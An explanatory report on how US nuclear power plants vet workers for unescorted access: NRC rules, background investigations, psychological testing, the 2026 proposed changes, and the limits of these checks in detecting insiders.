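# Access authorization and behavioral observation at US nuclear power plants, and whether the model fits AI developers

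## What the access authorization program is, who it covers and how it came about

Access authorization is how the companies that run US nuclear power plants decide who may enter the sensitive parts of a plant without an escort. It is meant to guard against insiders, people who would use their legitimate access to damage the plant or help someone else do so. Most plant workers hold no government security clearance. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, requires each license holder, or licensee, to run its own vetting program. The requirement is in section 73.56 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.56).

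The program grants workers unescorted access, which can cover the plant's guarded zone, called the protected area, and the vital areas within it. The vital areas hold the equipment whose loss could endanger the public. An applicant for access goes through a background investigation, a psychological assessment, and drug and alcohol testing. Companion rules on fitness for duty, 10 CFR Part 26, require the testing. For as long as the person keeps access, co-workers and supervisors must watch for worrying conduct and report it.

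### The company decides and the government inspects

The NRC sets the standard that a worker must meet. Its current rule, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a licensee's program to provide "high assurance" that the people in it are "trustworthy and reliable". That means they pose no unreasonable risk to public health and safety or to national security, including the risk that they might sabotage the plant and release radiation.

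The licensee decides whether a particular person meets the standard. Contractors may gather much of the information, and a licensee may accept a contractor's whole program as part of its own, but only a licensee can grant unescorted access. The licensee's reviewing official must weigh all the required information before granting access, but can deny it as soon as something disqualifying turns up. The rule's one exception to the licensee's control is that a plant must admit anyone the NRC has certified as suitable.

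The government's part in an ordinary case is therefore limited. The FBI uses the applicant's fingerprints to supply criminal records. The NRC approves the plant's security plan, which includes the access program, and inspects how the company carries it out. The company must also audit itself. No federal official interviews the applicant's references or decides whether the applicant is fit to enter.

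For a security clearance, by contrast, a government agency investigates the person and a government official decides whether that person may see classified information. Unescorted access to a power plant carries no right to see classified information. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the NRC uses "access authorization" for both. In its separate regulations on personnel clearances, the phrase refers to a government decision and appears beside "employment clearance", the agency's finding that someone is eligible to work for the NRC.

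The advantage of leaving the decision with the company is that it sees its workers every day and can act on a concern within hours. But the company also has a conflict of interest, because it is judging applicants for jobs it needs to fill, often on a tight schedule. Audits and inspections are the main check on that pressure.

### Who the program covers

The rule requires every licensee to put four groups of people through the program. The largest is everyone who is to have unescorted access to a protected or vital area, including contractors' staff.

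The program also covers anyone whose duties allow them to act "by electronic means, either on site or remotely" in ways that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. A network engineer who works from another state and never enters the plant can fall under the same program as a control room operator.

The program also covers the people who defend the plant, such as armed officers, alarm station operators and the leaders of tactical response teams. It also applies to those who do the vetting, namely the reviewing official and any contractor staff who review cases. Licensees may choose to include other people.

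The rule sets detailed requirements for the people who do the vetting. A psychologist who assesses applicants, or an administrator who manages the database of personal files, must either be covered by the program or pass a very similar evaluation. Outside screeners who only collect and process information face a shorter check of their identity, local criminal record, credit, character and last three years of employment. These checks matter because a dishonest screener could let an insider through, and the files would help anyone looking for an employee to blackmail or bribe.

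Among those with access, people in the most sensitive jobs form what the industry calls the critical group. According to the eCFR text, it consists of:

- site security supervisors and managers, security training instructors and corporate security managers, who know how the plant's defenses work;
- people who can grant unescorted access, including the managers of the access program;
- people who search for weapons, explosives and other contraband;
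- people with access to, extensive knowledge of or administrative control over the plant's digital systems, including network administrators and the IT staff who secure the networks;
- armed security officers, armed responders, alarm station operators, response team leaders and armorers;
- reactor operators, senior reactor operators and the "non-licensed" operators who run and monitor equipment, mostly outside the control room.

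Membership in the critical group depends on what a person could do, disable or disclose, and has little to do with seniority. A guard who searches bags is included, for example, but a plant's chief financial officer is not. Licensees must repeat criminal and credit checks within five years for ordinary workers and within three years for the critical group, whose members also need a new psychological assessment within five years. Members of the group also have a clinical interview when they first apply, whatever their score on the written psychological test.

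### From a federal clearance plan to the 2009 rule

The NRC first planned to require government clearances. In the 1970s it proposed a rule that would require security clearances for personnel at both power reactors and uranium fuel facilities, as an official told the commissioners in an NRC transcript. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky asked whether the plan distinguished between the two kinds of site.

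An NRC record of the decision to publish the proposal includes one commissioner's written objection that "no convincing justification has thus far been developed" for having the government run the program. The commissioner added that nobody had systematically studied what industry was already doing to make sure its employees were trustworthy, and that this experience might supply the outline of a workable alternative. A hearing board took evidence and reported, and the commissioners met to consider its findings on June 5, 1979 (transcript in NRC, *Discussion of SECY-79-319 Hearing Board Report in Clearance Rule Proceeding*, 1979).

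According to NRC's *Access Authorization Programs*, the agency published 10 CFR 73.56 for power reactors on May 29, 1991, and put the licensee in charge of vetting. The rule made vetting a binding part of every plant's security plan. The accompanying guidance, NRC's *Access authorization program for nuclear power plants*, already contained the goal of "high assurance" and the words "trustworthy and reliable". NRC (1991) described three elements meant to complement one another: a background investigation to uncover past actions, a psychological assessment to evaluate traits that might affect reliability, and behavioral observation that would continue after the person started work.

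That arrangement stood for a decade. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC advised licensees to be more careful about whom they let in, and it repeated the advice in October. On February 25, 2002, it issued an order making some of its advice compulsory. On January 7, 2003, it issued an order specifically on access authorization, EA-02-261, which took effect immediately and added to the requirements of the 1991 rule.

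The details of what the 2003 order added are not public, because the NRC protects them as Safeguards Information, a category of unclassified but restricted security information. NRC (2009) disclosed only that the orders of those years had together led to tighter control of who came on site and to "expanded, expedited, and more thorough employee background investigations". In April 2004 the agency endorsed NEI 03-01, a manual that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote for carrying out the program.

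An order binds only the licensees who receive it, and the NRC wanted general requirements that would also apply to future plants. It proposed a new security rule in October 2006, received 48 comment letters, and issued the final version in March 2009, with compliance due by March 31, 2010. Most of the program in force today dates from that rule. According to the NRC, the new access requirements included:

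- coverage of people who could harm the plant by electronic means;
- sharing of information about workers between reactor licensees;
- wider duties of behavioral observation and stronger psychological assessment;
- repeat checks of criminal and credit history for everyone with unescorted access;
- psychological reassessment every five years for certain critical jobs.

The 1991 design relied on a close initial check and on colleagues' vigilance afterwards. Since 2009, the licensee has also had to recheck records at fixed intervals, which gives it some chance of learning about an arrest or large debts that nobody at work had noticed.

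### A lighter program for plants that could do less harm

On March 30, 2026, the NRC published 10 CFR Part 53, a new licensing framework for advanced reactors. With it came a second, lighter access program, 10 CFR 73.120 (eCFR, *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*). It is open only to Part 53 plants that pass a separate test showing that sabotage there could do little harm to the public.

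The lighter program covers the same four groups of people and keeps the same division of labor, with a reviewing official at the company making the decision. Applicants still undergo a background investigation with fingerprinting and a credit check. Workers must still report their own arrests, and each other's worrying behavior. The main differences are these:

| | Full program (10 CFR 73.56) | Lighter program (10 CFR 73.120) |
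|---|---|---|
| Psychological assessment | Before first access, then within every 5 years for the critical group | None |
| Training in behavioral observation | Examination before access, then a refresher or examination about every 12 months | No set examination or refresher |
| Criminal history recheck | Within 5 years, or 3 for the critical group | Within 10 years |
| Start of the program | Before fuel enters the protected area | Before fuel first goes into the reactor |

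The reasoning is that the depth of vetting should depend on how much harm an insider could do. NRC (2026) explains this in a June 2026 proposal to open the lighter program to plants licensed under the older Parts 50 and 52 as well. To qualify, a licensee would have to show that its plant has no "achievable target sets", meaning that no combination of equipment a realistic attacker could disable would lead to a release of radiation above a set dose limit. The licensee would have to show this without counting on any active measure, such as an operator stepping in or guards fighting off the attack. For plants that pass, the agency considers it reasonable to drop the psychological assessment and the full observation training because human actions there pose a lower security risk. Staff could instead receive minimal guidance on reporting, like that of the "If you see something, say something"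 campaign.

The argument depends on the condition about active measures. If a plant is safe only because its operators and guards do their jobs, their reliability is part of the safety case and has to be checked, but there is much less reason to check it if the plant would stay safe whatever they did. The argument is limited because it relies on an engineering analysis correctly anticipating what a knowledgeable employee might try, and because the test counts only radiation released to the public. The test would not cover an insider who wanted to wreck expensive equipment or shut off the power supply.

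The change would mostly affect reactors not yet built. The NRC expects the alternatives in its proposal to suit mainly designs that use a coolant other than ordinary water and have safety or security features built in from the start. Today's large water-cooled reactors would stay under the full program.

### The 2026 proposed rule

The extension of the lighter program is part of a much larger package, "Modernizing Security Requirements", which also revises the full program. The package originated in Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025 to reform the NRC. Section 5(g) of the order instructs the agency to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". NRC (2026) announced the proposal on June 23, 2026. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the existing regulations reflected "the threats and technologies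 of the past" and that the NRC could remove unnecessary burden without compromising security. The text appeared in the Federal Register three days later.

The NRC estimates that the package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. That is roughly $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. These figures cover drug testing, guard training, spent fuel storage and the handling of classified information as well as access authorization, so they are of little use for estimating what vetting alone costs.

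The NRC has proposed changing the standard in 10 CFR 73.56 from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance", the term it uses in its safety rules. The agency says this changes nothing of substance, because the Commission decided in October 2016 that the two phrases are functionally equivalent and that nobody should apply the security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. If that is right, the practical loosening comes from the package's amendments to checks, reviews and audits. Still, a licensee would probably prefer to defend a borderline decision under the "reasonable assurance" standard.

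The proposal was not final by early December 2026. The executive order gave the NRC 18 months to overhaul its rules, and in March the agency said it was on target for the November 23 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). An NRC schedule listed the security rule for release on the deadline. By September 1 the expected date had slipped to January 12, 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Two weeks later Nieh told Reuters that the wider overhaul would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). In late October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under the order, which concerned reusing test data from government reactor projects, according to gHale (2026), in *Rule to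 Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*. Operating plants remain bound by the existing 10 CFR 73.56 until the NRC finishes the security rule.

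## The background investigation

The background investigation covers what an applicant did before asking for unescorted access. The federal rule, 10 CFR 73.56(d), lists seven elements, beginning with the applicant's consent and ending with an FBI criminal record. According to the eCFR, the reviewing official may rely on the results for only 30 days.

The industry manual, NEI 03-01, covers many practical questions that the rule leaves open. Its fourth revision, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), specifies what investigators should ask employers and what evidence they may accept. A licensee that writes the manual into its security plan acknowledges that the NRC can enforce the manual like a regulation.

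### What investigators ask, and whom

Investigators may not start any check until the applicant signs a consent form, which also authorizes licensees to share what they learn with one another. The applicant can withdraw consent at any time, but that ends the application, and other licensees can see the record of the withdrawal. Investigators then finish any check already under way and start no new ones. These rules make it harder for someone who expects a bad result to drop out at one plant and start over at another.

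The applicant then fills out a personal history questionnaire for the investigators to check. Under the manual, it must include the applicant's criminal history since age 18. Workers whose last access ended on good terms within the past three years need only cover the time since it ended. Applicants must also disclose any earlier denial of access at a nuclear plant. Falsifying the questionnaire is sufficient cause for a licensee to deny access, regardless of what the applicant hid.

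The applicant shows an official photo ID to prove identity, and the investigator compares it with the person. The investigator must also confirm that the Social Security number belongs to the applicant, usually by cross-checking it against other findings, and determine whether the fingerprint results match the claimed identity.

Licensees must validate the immigration status that foreign nationals claim. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reminded them of this duty in a February 2026 notice, *Personnel Access Authorization Requirements For Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals*. Licensees had told the agency that a Department of Homeland Security database sometimes shows people as ineligible for employment when they may still lawfully conduct business in the country. In response, the NRC clarified that licensees may also validate a person's status from other information taken together.

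Employment history takes the most work. Investigators ask employers when the person worked there, why they left, whether the company would rehire them, and whether they have a disciplinary record. The manual adds nine questions, nearly all about drugs and alcohol, such as whether the person ever refused a test or tried to cheat on one. For military service, the investigator needs the character of the service and the reason for separation. Someone who was studying has to show that they were enrolled in classes and got grades that indicate real participation.

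The investigator must also find out what the applicant did while unemployed. For gaps of 30 days or more, the manual allows references or relatives to confirm this. The rules are stricter for self-employment. Investigators should first try sources such as tax records, an accountant or clients, and may turn to relatives only after documenting that the other sources failed.

If a former employer or school refuses to help, or does not reply within three business days, the investigator records this and seeks confirmation from at least one source not already used. The industry calls this standard "best effort". According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010), the substitute could be a co-worker, a reference named on the application, or a document such as a pay stub or W-2 tax form.

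Partial answers from employers seem to be a bigger problem than no reply. Industry and NRC staff told the auditors that many employers confirm an applicant's dates but refuse to discuss performance because they fear lawsuits. A pay stub does not supply the missing information, since it shows only that the person held the job. The manual also treats an employer's reply as sufficient if the employer confirmed the dates and answered the other questions "in accordance with its policy on providing information". Read literally, that could cover a company whose policy is to give out only dates. The licensee must still have enough information overall to make a decision.

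The credit check covers the applicant's full file at a national credit-reporting agency and includes a search for signs of fraud or misuse of Social Security numbers. The rule sets no minimum score or debt limit, so the reviewing official has to judge what a bad file means. If an applicant has lived abroad and lacks seven years of US credit history, the licensee must document its attempts to get financial information from a relevant body in the other country.

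Finally, investigators ask references about the applicant's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. Close relatives and members of the applicant's household cannot serve as references, though a relative can vouch for a gap in employment. Under the manual, an applicant may challenge damaging information but has no right to learn who supplied it. A licensee must corroborate information from an unnamed source before using it to deny access.

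### How a private company gets FBI records

Congress provided the legal authority in August 1986, when it added section 149 to the Atomic Energy Act. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks*, directs the NRC to make licensees fingerprint everyone they allow unescorted access to a reactor. The NRC passes the prints to the Attorney General, who oversees the FBI, and the licensee pays for the check. The results come back to the NRC, which may give them to the licensee "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a private company can receive them even if other laws might restrict their release.

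The 1986 version applied only to reactor licensees and applicants for reactor licenses. In 2005 Congress extended it to other NRC-regulated businesses whose radioactive material or property the agency considers significant enough to warrant it.

The law also protects the people whose records licensees see. A licensee may use the records only to decide about access to the plant or to restricted security information. It cannot deny someone access solely because of an arrest that led to a dismissal or an acquittal, or an arrest more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. A reviewing official may still weigh such an arrest alongside other evidence.

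The NRC's companion rule, 10 CFR 73.57, sets out a procedure for these protections. In the version published by FindLaw, a legal reference site, the licensee must show the applicant the FBI record before making a final decision to deny access. The applicant then has at least 10 days to begin challenging an entry, with either the police agency that supplied it or the FBI. If the applicant does, the licensee cannot deny access because of the record until the FBI confirms or corrects it. The rule also forbids using the record to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex or age.

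Some people need no new fingerprints, including police officers acting in an official capacity and people employed at the plant who hold an active government security clearance. A licensee can also reuse another licensee's results if the worker asks in writing for the file to be transferred.

The employment check covers three years at most, but the reviewing official must evaluate the entire criminal record. The official must therefore consider a 20-year-old conviction but may never learn that the applicant was dismissed from a job four years ago.

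### Comparison with the terrorist watchlist

The watchlist comparison is a separate federal step that 73.56(d) does not list among the elements of the investigation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that the NRC made an agreement with the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center in 2006 to support the comparison. Information about people with access still goes to the center, now called the Threat Screening Center, and the NRC cites this reporting in its 2026 proposal as one reason for confidence in the workforce.

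Much of the detail is restricted. The public version of the 2010 audit blacks out nearly all of its finding on the NRC's procedures for screening people with unescorted access, including the recommendation. The comparison draws on the government's knowledge of suspected terrorists, which a company could not obtain for itself, but it can identify only people the government already suspects.

### A worked example

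Consider a contract pipefitter who has never worked at a nuclear plant and applies for unescorted access on March 2, 2026. The investigation looks back three years, or to the applicant's 18th birthday if that is more recent. For the last year, the investigator must contact every employer, however short the job. For each calendar month of the two years before that, the investigator contacts only the employer for whom the applicant claims to have worked longest. The pipefitter has had five employers in the three years, and one long gap:

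| Dates | Occupation | Whom the investigator must ask |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 30, 2024 | Shipyard | The shipyard |
| May 1 to May 9, 2024 | Food processing plant | Nobody |
| May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025 | Refinery contractor | The contractor |
| July 1 to September 14, 2025 | Unemployed | A reference or relative |
| September 15 to September 26, 2025 | Boiler repair firm | The repair firm |
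| October 6, 2025 to the present | Pipeline company | The pipeline company |

The investigator does not have to check the food processing plant, because in May 2024 the pipefitter worked there for 9 days and for the refinery contractor for 19. If the food plant fired the pipefitter for stealing tools and did not call the police, the licensee would probably not find out unless the pipefitter admitted it. The boiler repair job was almost as short, but it falls within the last year, so the investigator has to call the firm. The manual does not require a check on the nine days between the last two jobs, because the gap is shorter than 30 days.

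Suppose the shipyard has since closed. After three business days without a reply, the investigator notes this in the file and looks for someone else who can confirm the job, perhaps a former co-worker. The investigator also runs the credit check, speaks to references and sends off the fingerprints. If this takes more than 30 days, the manual requires the pipefitter to update the questionnaire, unless a behavioral observation program already covers the pipefitter.

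The look-back rule focuses the investigation on the most recent year and on long jobs, which is reasonable if recent conduct is the best guide and long-term employers know a worker best. But if a worker had a single bad episode in a short job more than a year ago, there is a fair chance it won't appear in the file.

### Shorter checks after a break

Plants need large numbers of temporary workers when they shut down for refueling and maintenance, and many of these workers move from one plant's shutdown to the next. Repeating the whole investigation each time would be slow and would mostly turn up the same facts. The rule therefore allows shorter checks for people whose last access ended favorably. The amount of checking depends on how long the person has been without access:

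- **Up to 30 days:** The licensee needs only consent, an updated personal history and proof of identity.
- **31 to 365 days:** The licensee must also check employment during the break, contacting the longest employer in each month. It may restore access first and finish this check within five business days.
- **More than 365 days but less than three years:** The investigator covers the whole period since the person last had access, contacting every employer in the last year and the longest employer in each earlier month. The person also takes a new psychological assessment.
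- **Three years or more:** The person starts again as a new applicant.

If the pipefitter finishes a job at one plant in April and applies to another in September, the second plant's licensee can therefore restore access before anyone has called the pipefitter's summer employers. The licensee can take another five business days to finish the check if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing potentially disqualifying in the past five years. If the check is still unfinished after that, the licensee must withdraw access until it is done. In the slowest permitted case, a worker could complete a two-week job inside the plant before the employment check was finished.

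That is a concession to the schedule of plant shutdowns, but the risk is limited because the worker has already passed one full investigation and the unchecked period is a year at most. The gap would matter most if someone recruited or pressured a worker between jobs, but a call to a summer employer would be unlikely to reveal that.

### Rechecks and the 2026 proposals

When a licensee repeats the criminal and credit checks, at the five-year or three-year mark, it must complete the two within 30 days of each other. If it misses the deadline, it must withdraw the worker's access until the checks are complete and the reviewing official has evaluated them. The rule does not require the licensee to contact references or former employers again, since it can now rely on the worker's supervisors and co-workers.

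The NRC has proposed ending the credit rechecks while keeping the credit check for new applicants. It argues that operating experience has shown repeat checks to "add little value" and that criminal history updates and behavioral observation are better at identifying people who have become a concern. Its explanation includes no supporting figures.

The argument is stronger for heavy drinking and threats than for debt. Co-workers may well notice drinking or threats long before these affect a credit file, but a worker who owes a great deal of money may have no arrests and seem normal at work, and could be a good target for bribery. But a check every five years is a crude way to find financial trouble, because a worker who falls into debt soon after one check can go unnoticed until the next. Dropping the rechecks would probably do little harm for most workers, but the case for dropping them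 is weaker for network administrators and armed guards, whose help would be more useful to an attacker.

The proposal would also lengthen the interval between criminal history rechecks for the critical group from three years to five, the same as for everyone else. The NRC gives no separate reason for this in its discussion of the access changes.

For licensees that join a government monitoring program, the interval would become 10 years for all workers, including the critical group. The main example is the FBI's Record of Arrest and Prosecution Background service, or Rap Back. A subscriber registers people who have already had a fingerprint check, and the service automatically notifies the subscriber of new criminal activity linked to them. The NRC reasons that a company receiving these notices has much less need to repeat the check.

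On arrests, the NRC's reasoning is persuasive. Workers must report their own arrests, but if one does not, the licensee could remain unaware for most of the five years between rechecks. A prompt notice would be far better, if police report the arrest to the FBI and the licensee acts on the notice. The 10-year recheck would remain as a backstop.

The NRC would also let managers at participating licensees re-approve the list of people who may enter each vital area every six months, instead of at least every 31 days as they must now. This second concession has less to do with arrests, because the list is meant to include only people who still need to enter for their work, and an arrest notice doesn't show whether someone does.

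The proposed text would also drop the explicit duties to validate Social Security numbers and foreign nationals' immigration status, only months after the NRC reminded licensees about the immigration check. The agency says this would give licensees flexibility and that some of the approved methods would stay in its guidance. But licensees do not have to follow guidance. The rule would still require them to verify a person's true identity and compare it with any fingerprint results.

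Some critics object to the whole package. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) argues that the proposal weakens security requirements across the board while the NRC is also cutting its inspections. Lyman, the director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, is mainly concerned with armed attacks and does not discuss credit rechecks or Rap Back. The point about inspections still applies to both, because inspections matter more when a rule leaves more to the licensee's judgment.

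### What the investigation can miss

A background investigation cannot find an intention that has left no trace or that someone forms later. Sharif Mobley, whom authorities in Yemen arrested in 2010 as a suspected al Qaeda member, had passed the checks to work as a laborer at six US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. NRC managers told the agency's Office of the Inspector General that there was no evidence of radicalization before his most recent job at the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey. If that is right, a more thorough investigation before the earlier jobs would probably have found nothing either.

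Time spent abroad is hard to verify. The credit rule requires licensees to document their attempts to get foreign information, but the attempts do not have to succeed. The FBI's files consist largely of what American police and courts report, so a conviction in another country may not appear. In 2010 the auditors noted that the personal history questionnaires did not require applicants to disclose foreign travel. A US citizen who spent several months overseas without a job could list the time as unemployment, and under the manual a relative could confirm it.

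False histories are a different problem because the checks partly depend on one another. At the time of the audit, licensees validated Social Security numbers through employment records, credit files and references. They could not use E-Verify, the federal system for checking new hires, to validate the numbers of all their contractors' workers. Immigration officials said the law limited the system to confirming eligibility for employment. Someone who had lived under a stolen identity for years, with a job and a credit card in that name, might therefore have passed several checks.

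The "best effort" standard creates a similar weakness. A friend could pose as a former co-worker, or an applicant could forge a pay stub for a company that no longer exists. The requirement to find a source not already used makes this harder, but the new source may still not be independent of the applicant. Fingerprints are the best protection against a false identity because they do not depend on the applicant's story, but they can expose one only if the FBI already has the person's prints under another name.

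## The psychological assessment

10 CFR 73.56(e) requires a psychological assessment of first-time applicants and of people returning after more than a year without access. Assessors look for signs of mental disorder or personality problems that could make a person untrustworthy or unreliable.

### From the test to the recommendation

A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist with suitable training must conduct the assessment. According to the eCFR, it works as follows:

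1. The psychologist decides in advance what score on each scale of a test will trigger an interview.
2. The applicant takes a standardized, professionally accepted test that can indicate "disturbances in personality or psychopathology".
3. If the scores suggest a problem that could affect trustworthiness or reliability, a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews the applicant. Applicants for critical group jobs have an interview whatever their scores.
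4. If the psychologist finds anything that could affect the applicant's fitness, including a medical condition, the psychologist consults medical staff as needed.
5. The results and a recommendation go to the reviewing official.

The psychologist therefore only advises, and the rule lists no disqualifying diagnosis or score. In the explanation published with the current rule, *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that no single piece of information automatically bars a person from access.

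When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote the rule, some commenters wanted psychologists to be free to interview an applicant without giving the test. The NRC refused because it wanted the same test thresholds to apply to everyone, but it agreed that psychologists, not the industry, should set them. Two psychologists could therefore set different thresholds, so the same answers might lead to an interview at one plant but not at another.

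Another objection was that the procedure might conflict with professional ethics, which require psychologists to use methods that research supports. The NRC replied that under the American Psychological Association's code, psychologists are to follow the law where it conflicts with the code. That settles what a psychologist at a plant must do, but it doesn't show that the method is sound. As evidence of soundness, the agency cited "considerable bodies of research" and the long use of such tests by intelligence agencies. Long use is weak evidence, since an agency can use a test for decades without learning whom it wrongly rejected.

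Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2014 revision of the industry manual, someone must supervise the written test. If the scores cross a threshold, the licensee must give the interviewer any worrying information about drugs or alcohol from the background investigation, and the interviewer must pay particular attention to psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callousness and disregard for others. The interview is partly structured and need not be in person. If the psychologist refers the applicant to a physician, the physician reviews the applicant's job description and checks whether any prescribed medicine could impair judgment.

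The rule requires every assessment to include at least the written test, but the manual allows an interview instead for anyone outside the critical group if a language or cultural barrier would distort the test results.

The requirement for supervision addresses a problem described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Improper Administration and Control of Psychological Tests* (1988), which reported that some workers had taken the test unsupervised or at home. One licensee had used a shortened version with 414 of the 566 questions and adjusted the scores to account for the missing ones. The error rate was nearly 10%.

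### What the tests measure and how thresholds work

The rule does not name a test. The best known in this field is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), in which applicants mark a long series of statements about their feelings, beliefs and habits true or false. An older NRC report recommended the MMPI, the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire and a clinical interview for especially stressful jobs. It also recommended work simulations for some jobs. The NRC cited the MMPI's second version, the MMPI-2, in 2009. Pearson, the test's publisher, now promotes a third version for energy companies. Its *From pipeline to powerline* (2025) describes the MMPI-3 as a source of insight into impulse control and stress tolerance.

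A program scores the answers on a set of scales. Pearson's *MMPI-2 Nuclear Power Facility Adjustment Rating Report* (2014), a sample of the report a psychologist receives, shows an invented applicant's scores on ten clinical scales. These include scales for depression, paranoia, abnormally high energy, and conflict with authority and disregard for rules. Other scales cover addiction, post-traumatic stress and sense of responsibility. The MMPI also has scales that help a psychologist judge whether someone answered carelessly or denied ordinary faults to make a good impression.

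The program converts each raw score into a T score, where 50 is the average of a comparison group and 10 points is one standard deviation. Psychologists commonly treat a T score of 65 or higher on the MMPI-2 as elevated. The NRC's rule does not require that figure, and a psychologist may set the threshold for an interview higher or lower.

The choice of comparison group also matters. In another sample report for nuclear plants, Pearson discusses an applicant whose highest score is on the hysteria scale, an old name for a measure linked to physical complaints under stress. About 4% of the 1,138 men in the general comparison sample had an elevated score (65 or more) on this scale. Among male applicants to nuclear plants, only 1.3% had a peak score at that level. Applicants may be healthier than the general population, but they also have reason to present themselves well. A psychologist who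 expects them to do so might set a lower threshold for applicants than for the public.

Using many scales increases the number of people who need an interview. If each of ten scales independently flagged 4% of healthy applicants, about a third of healthy applicants would be flagged by at least one. Real scales overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 4%.

The 1988 notice is a rare source of figures. After the problems with unsupervised tests, licensees retested 148 contractor employees, 100 of whom already had unescorted access. At least 49 of the 100 needed an interview, and 2 of those later lost their jobs. These workers were not a typical sample, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not say whether the two had done anything wrong. Still, the figures suggest that crossing a threshold usually led to an interview and seldom to dismissal.

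### Reassessment of the critical group

The five-year reassessment applies only to the critical group, the people in the most sensitive jobs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission first proposed it for everyone with unescorted access, but industry commenters objected that it would cost a great deal and achieve little, and the commission agreed in 2009 to narrow the requirement.

Under the rule, a psychologist who discovers something worrying during a reassessment must inform the reviewing official within 24 hours. The psychologist must also tell the plant's medical staff, so that they can arrange an evaluation under the fitness-for-duty rules. The Nuclear Energy Institute's manual also requires the psychologist to consider the supervisor's latest annual review of the worker if it recorded a change in behavior. A licensee that misses the five-year deadline must move the worker to a less sensitive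 job or withdraw access until the assessment is complete.

For other workers, the first assessment does not expire if they remain under behavioral observation or return within a year. A maintenance worker who joins a plant at 25 and stays until retirement may take the test only once. The industry recognized this gap early. *Current nuclear employees with psychological difficulties*, a 1980s conference paper from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, pointed out that emotional difficulties can develop after a worker gains access. The program then depends on colleagues and supervisors to notice the change.

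In its discussion of access authorization, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes no change to the test or the five-year interval, apart from the relief for plants where sabotage could do little harm.

### How well the tests predict misconduct

The most useful study would test a large group of applicants, let all of them into plants, and check years later who had caused harm. No licensee could run this study, because it would have to admit people who had failed the test. Sabotage is also so rare that even a very large study might include no cases. *MMPI profiles of troubled employees*, another TVA conference paper from the 1980s, conceded that traditional predictive studies are "not feasible in security screening".

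The case for the MMPI therefore rests on construct validity, which is evidence that the test measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case mental disorder. The TVA paper noted that most of this evidence came from patients, which raised doubts about applying it to workers. It compared the scores of troubled employees at nuclear plants with the normal range in the industry. That is a sensible way to check whether the test detects illness in working people, but it doesn't show that the test can identify a future saboteur. The older NRC report that recommended the MMPI also called for research on how well such tests predict behavior at nuclear facilities.

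Two other studies from the period have similar limits. *Development of a formal measurement model for security screening* (Krug, 1981) combined 29 psychological variables into one index of risk for nuclear plants, with an estimated reliability of 0.92 out of 1. Reliability here means consistency, and an index can consistently rank people by a quality that has little to do with sabotage.

Berghausen (1988), in *Demographic, behavioral, and psychometric characteristics of persons denied unescorted access*, compared the drug and alcohol use, antisocial behavior and MMPI scores of people whom plants had turned away on psychological grounds with those of a random sample of people who appeared stable and had not been turned away. Such a study can show what psychologists consider when they reject someone, but not whether the rejections were right, because the people rejected never worked at the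 plant.

Researchers have better data on jobs where misconduct is more common. Sellbom, Fischler and Ben-Porath (2007), in *Identifying MMPI-2 Predictors of Police Officer Integrity and Misconduct*, found that officers' scores on certain scales were associated with later problems. Officers have already passed a screening, so such a study probably understates how well the test would work on all applicants. But police misconduct includes a wide range of fairly common behavior, so this association is weak evidence that the test would predict rare and deliberate acts.

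The best-studied tools for assessing honesty at work more broadly are integrity tests, which are questionnaires about attitudes to theft and rule-breaking. Unlike the MMPI, they are not designed to detect illness. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge et al., 2012) combined 104 studies and found a correlation of 0.32 with harmful behavior at work, after correcting for errors in how the studies measured that behavior. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.42 when workers reported their own misconduct but only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. Records miss a lot of misconduct, while people who admit to bad attitudes on a test may also be readier to admit to bad acts, so the true figure may lie in between. Even a correlation of 0.42 would leave a test wrong about many individuals.

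Another problem is that many insiders are not mentally ill. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten 2019), a paper on the systems that control nuclear weapons, describes a 1990 RAND study of 62 insider crimes in other industries. Money motivated 68% of the insiders who acted alone and 85% of those who conspired with outsiders. Anger at the employer and other emotional disturbance motivated most of the others who acted alone. A test for mental disorder might identify people who are angry or disturbed, but it is much less suited to finding a stable person who wants money or believes in a cause.

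Schouten also cites the view that more insiders turn against their employer after joining than join intending harm. If so, even an excellent test before hiring would have limited value in the long run. The evidence reasonably supports using the assessment to find illness and poor judgment, but gives very little support for using it to find saboteurs.

### The base-rate problem

The rarity of saboteurs would be a problem even for a much better test. In a purely hypothetical example, 100,000 workers, 10 of them would-be saboteurs, take a test that catches 80% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test would flag 8 saboteurs and about 5,000 innocent people.

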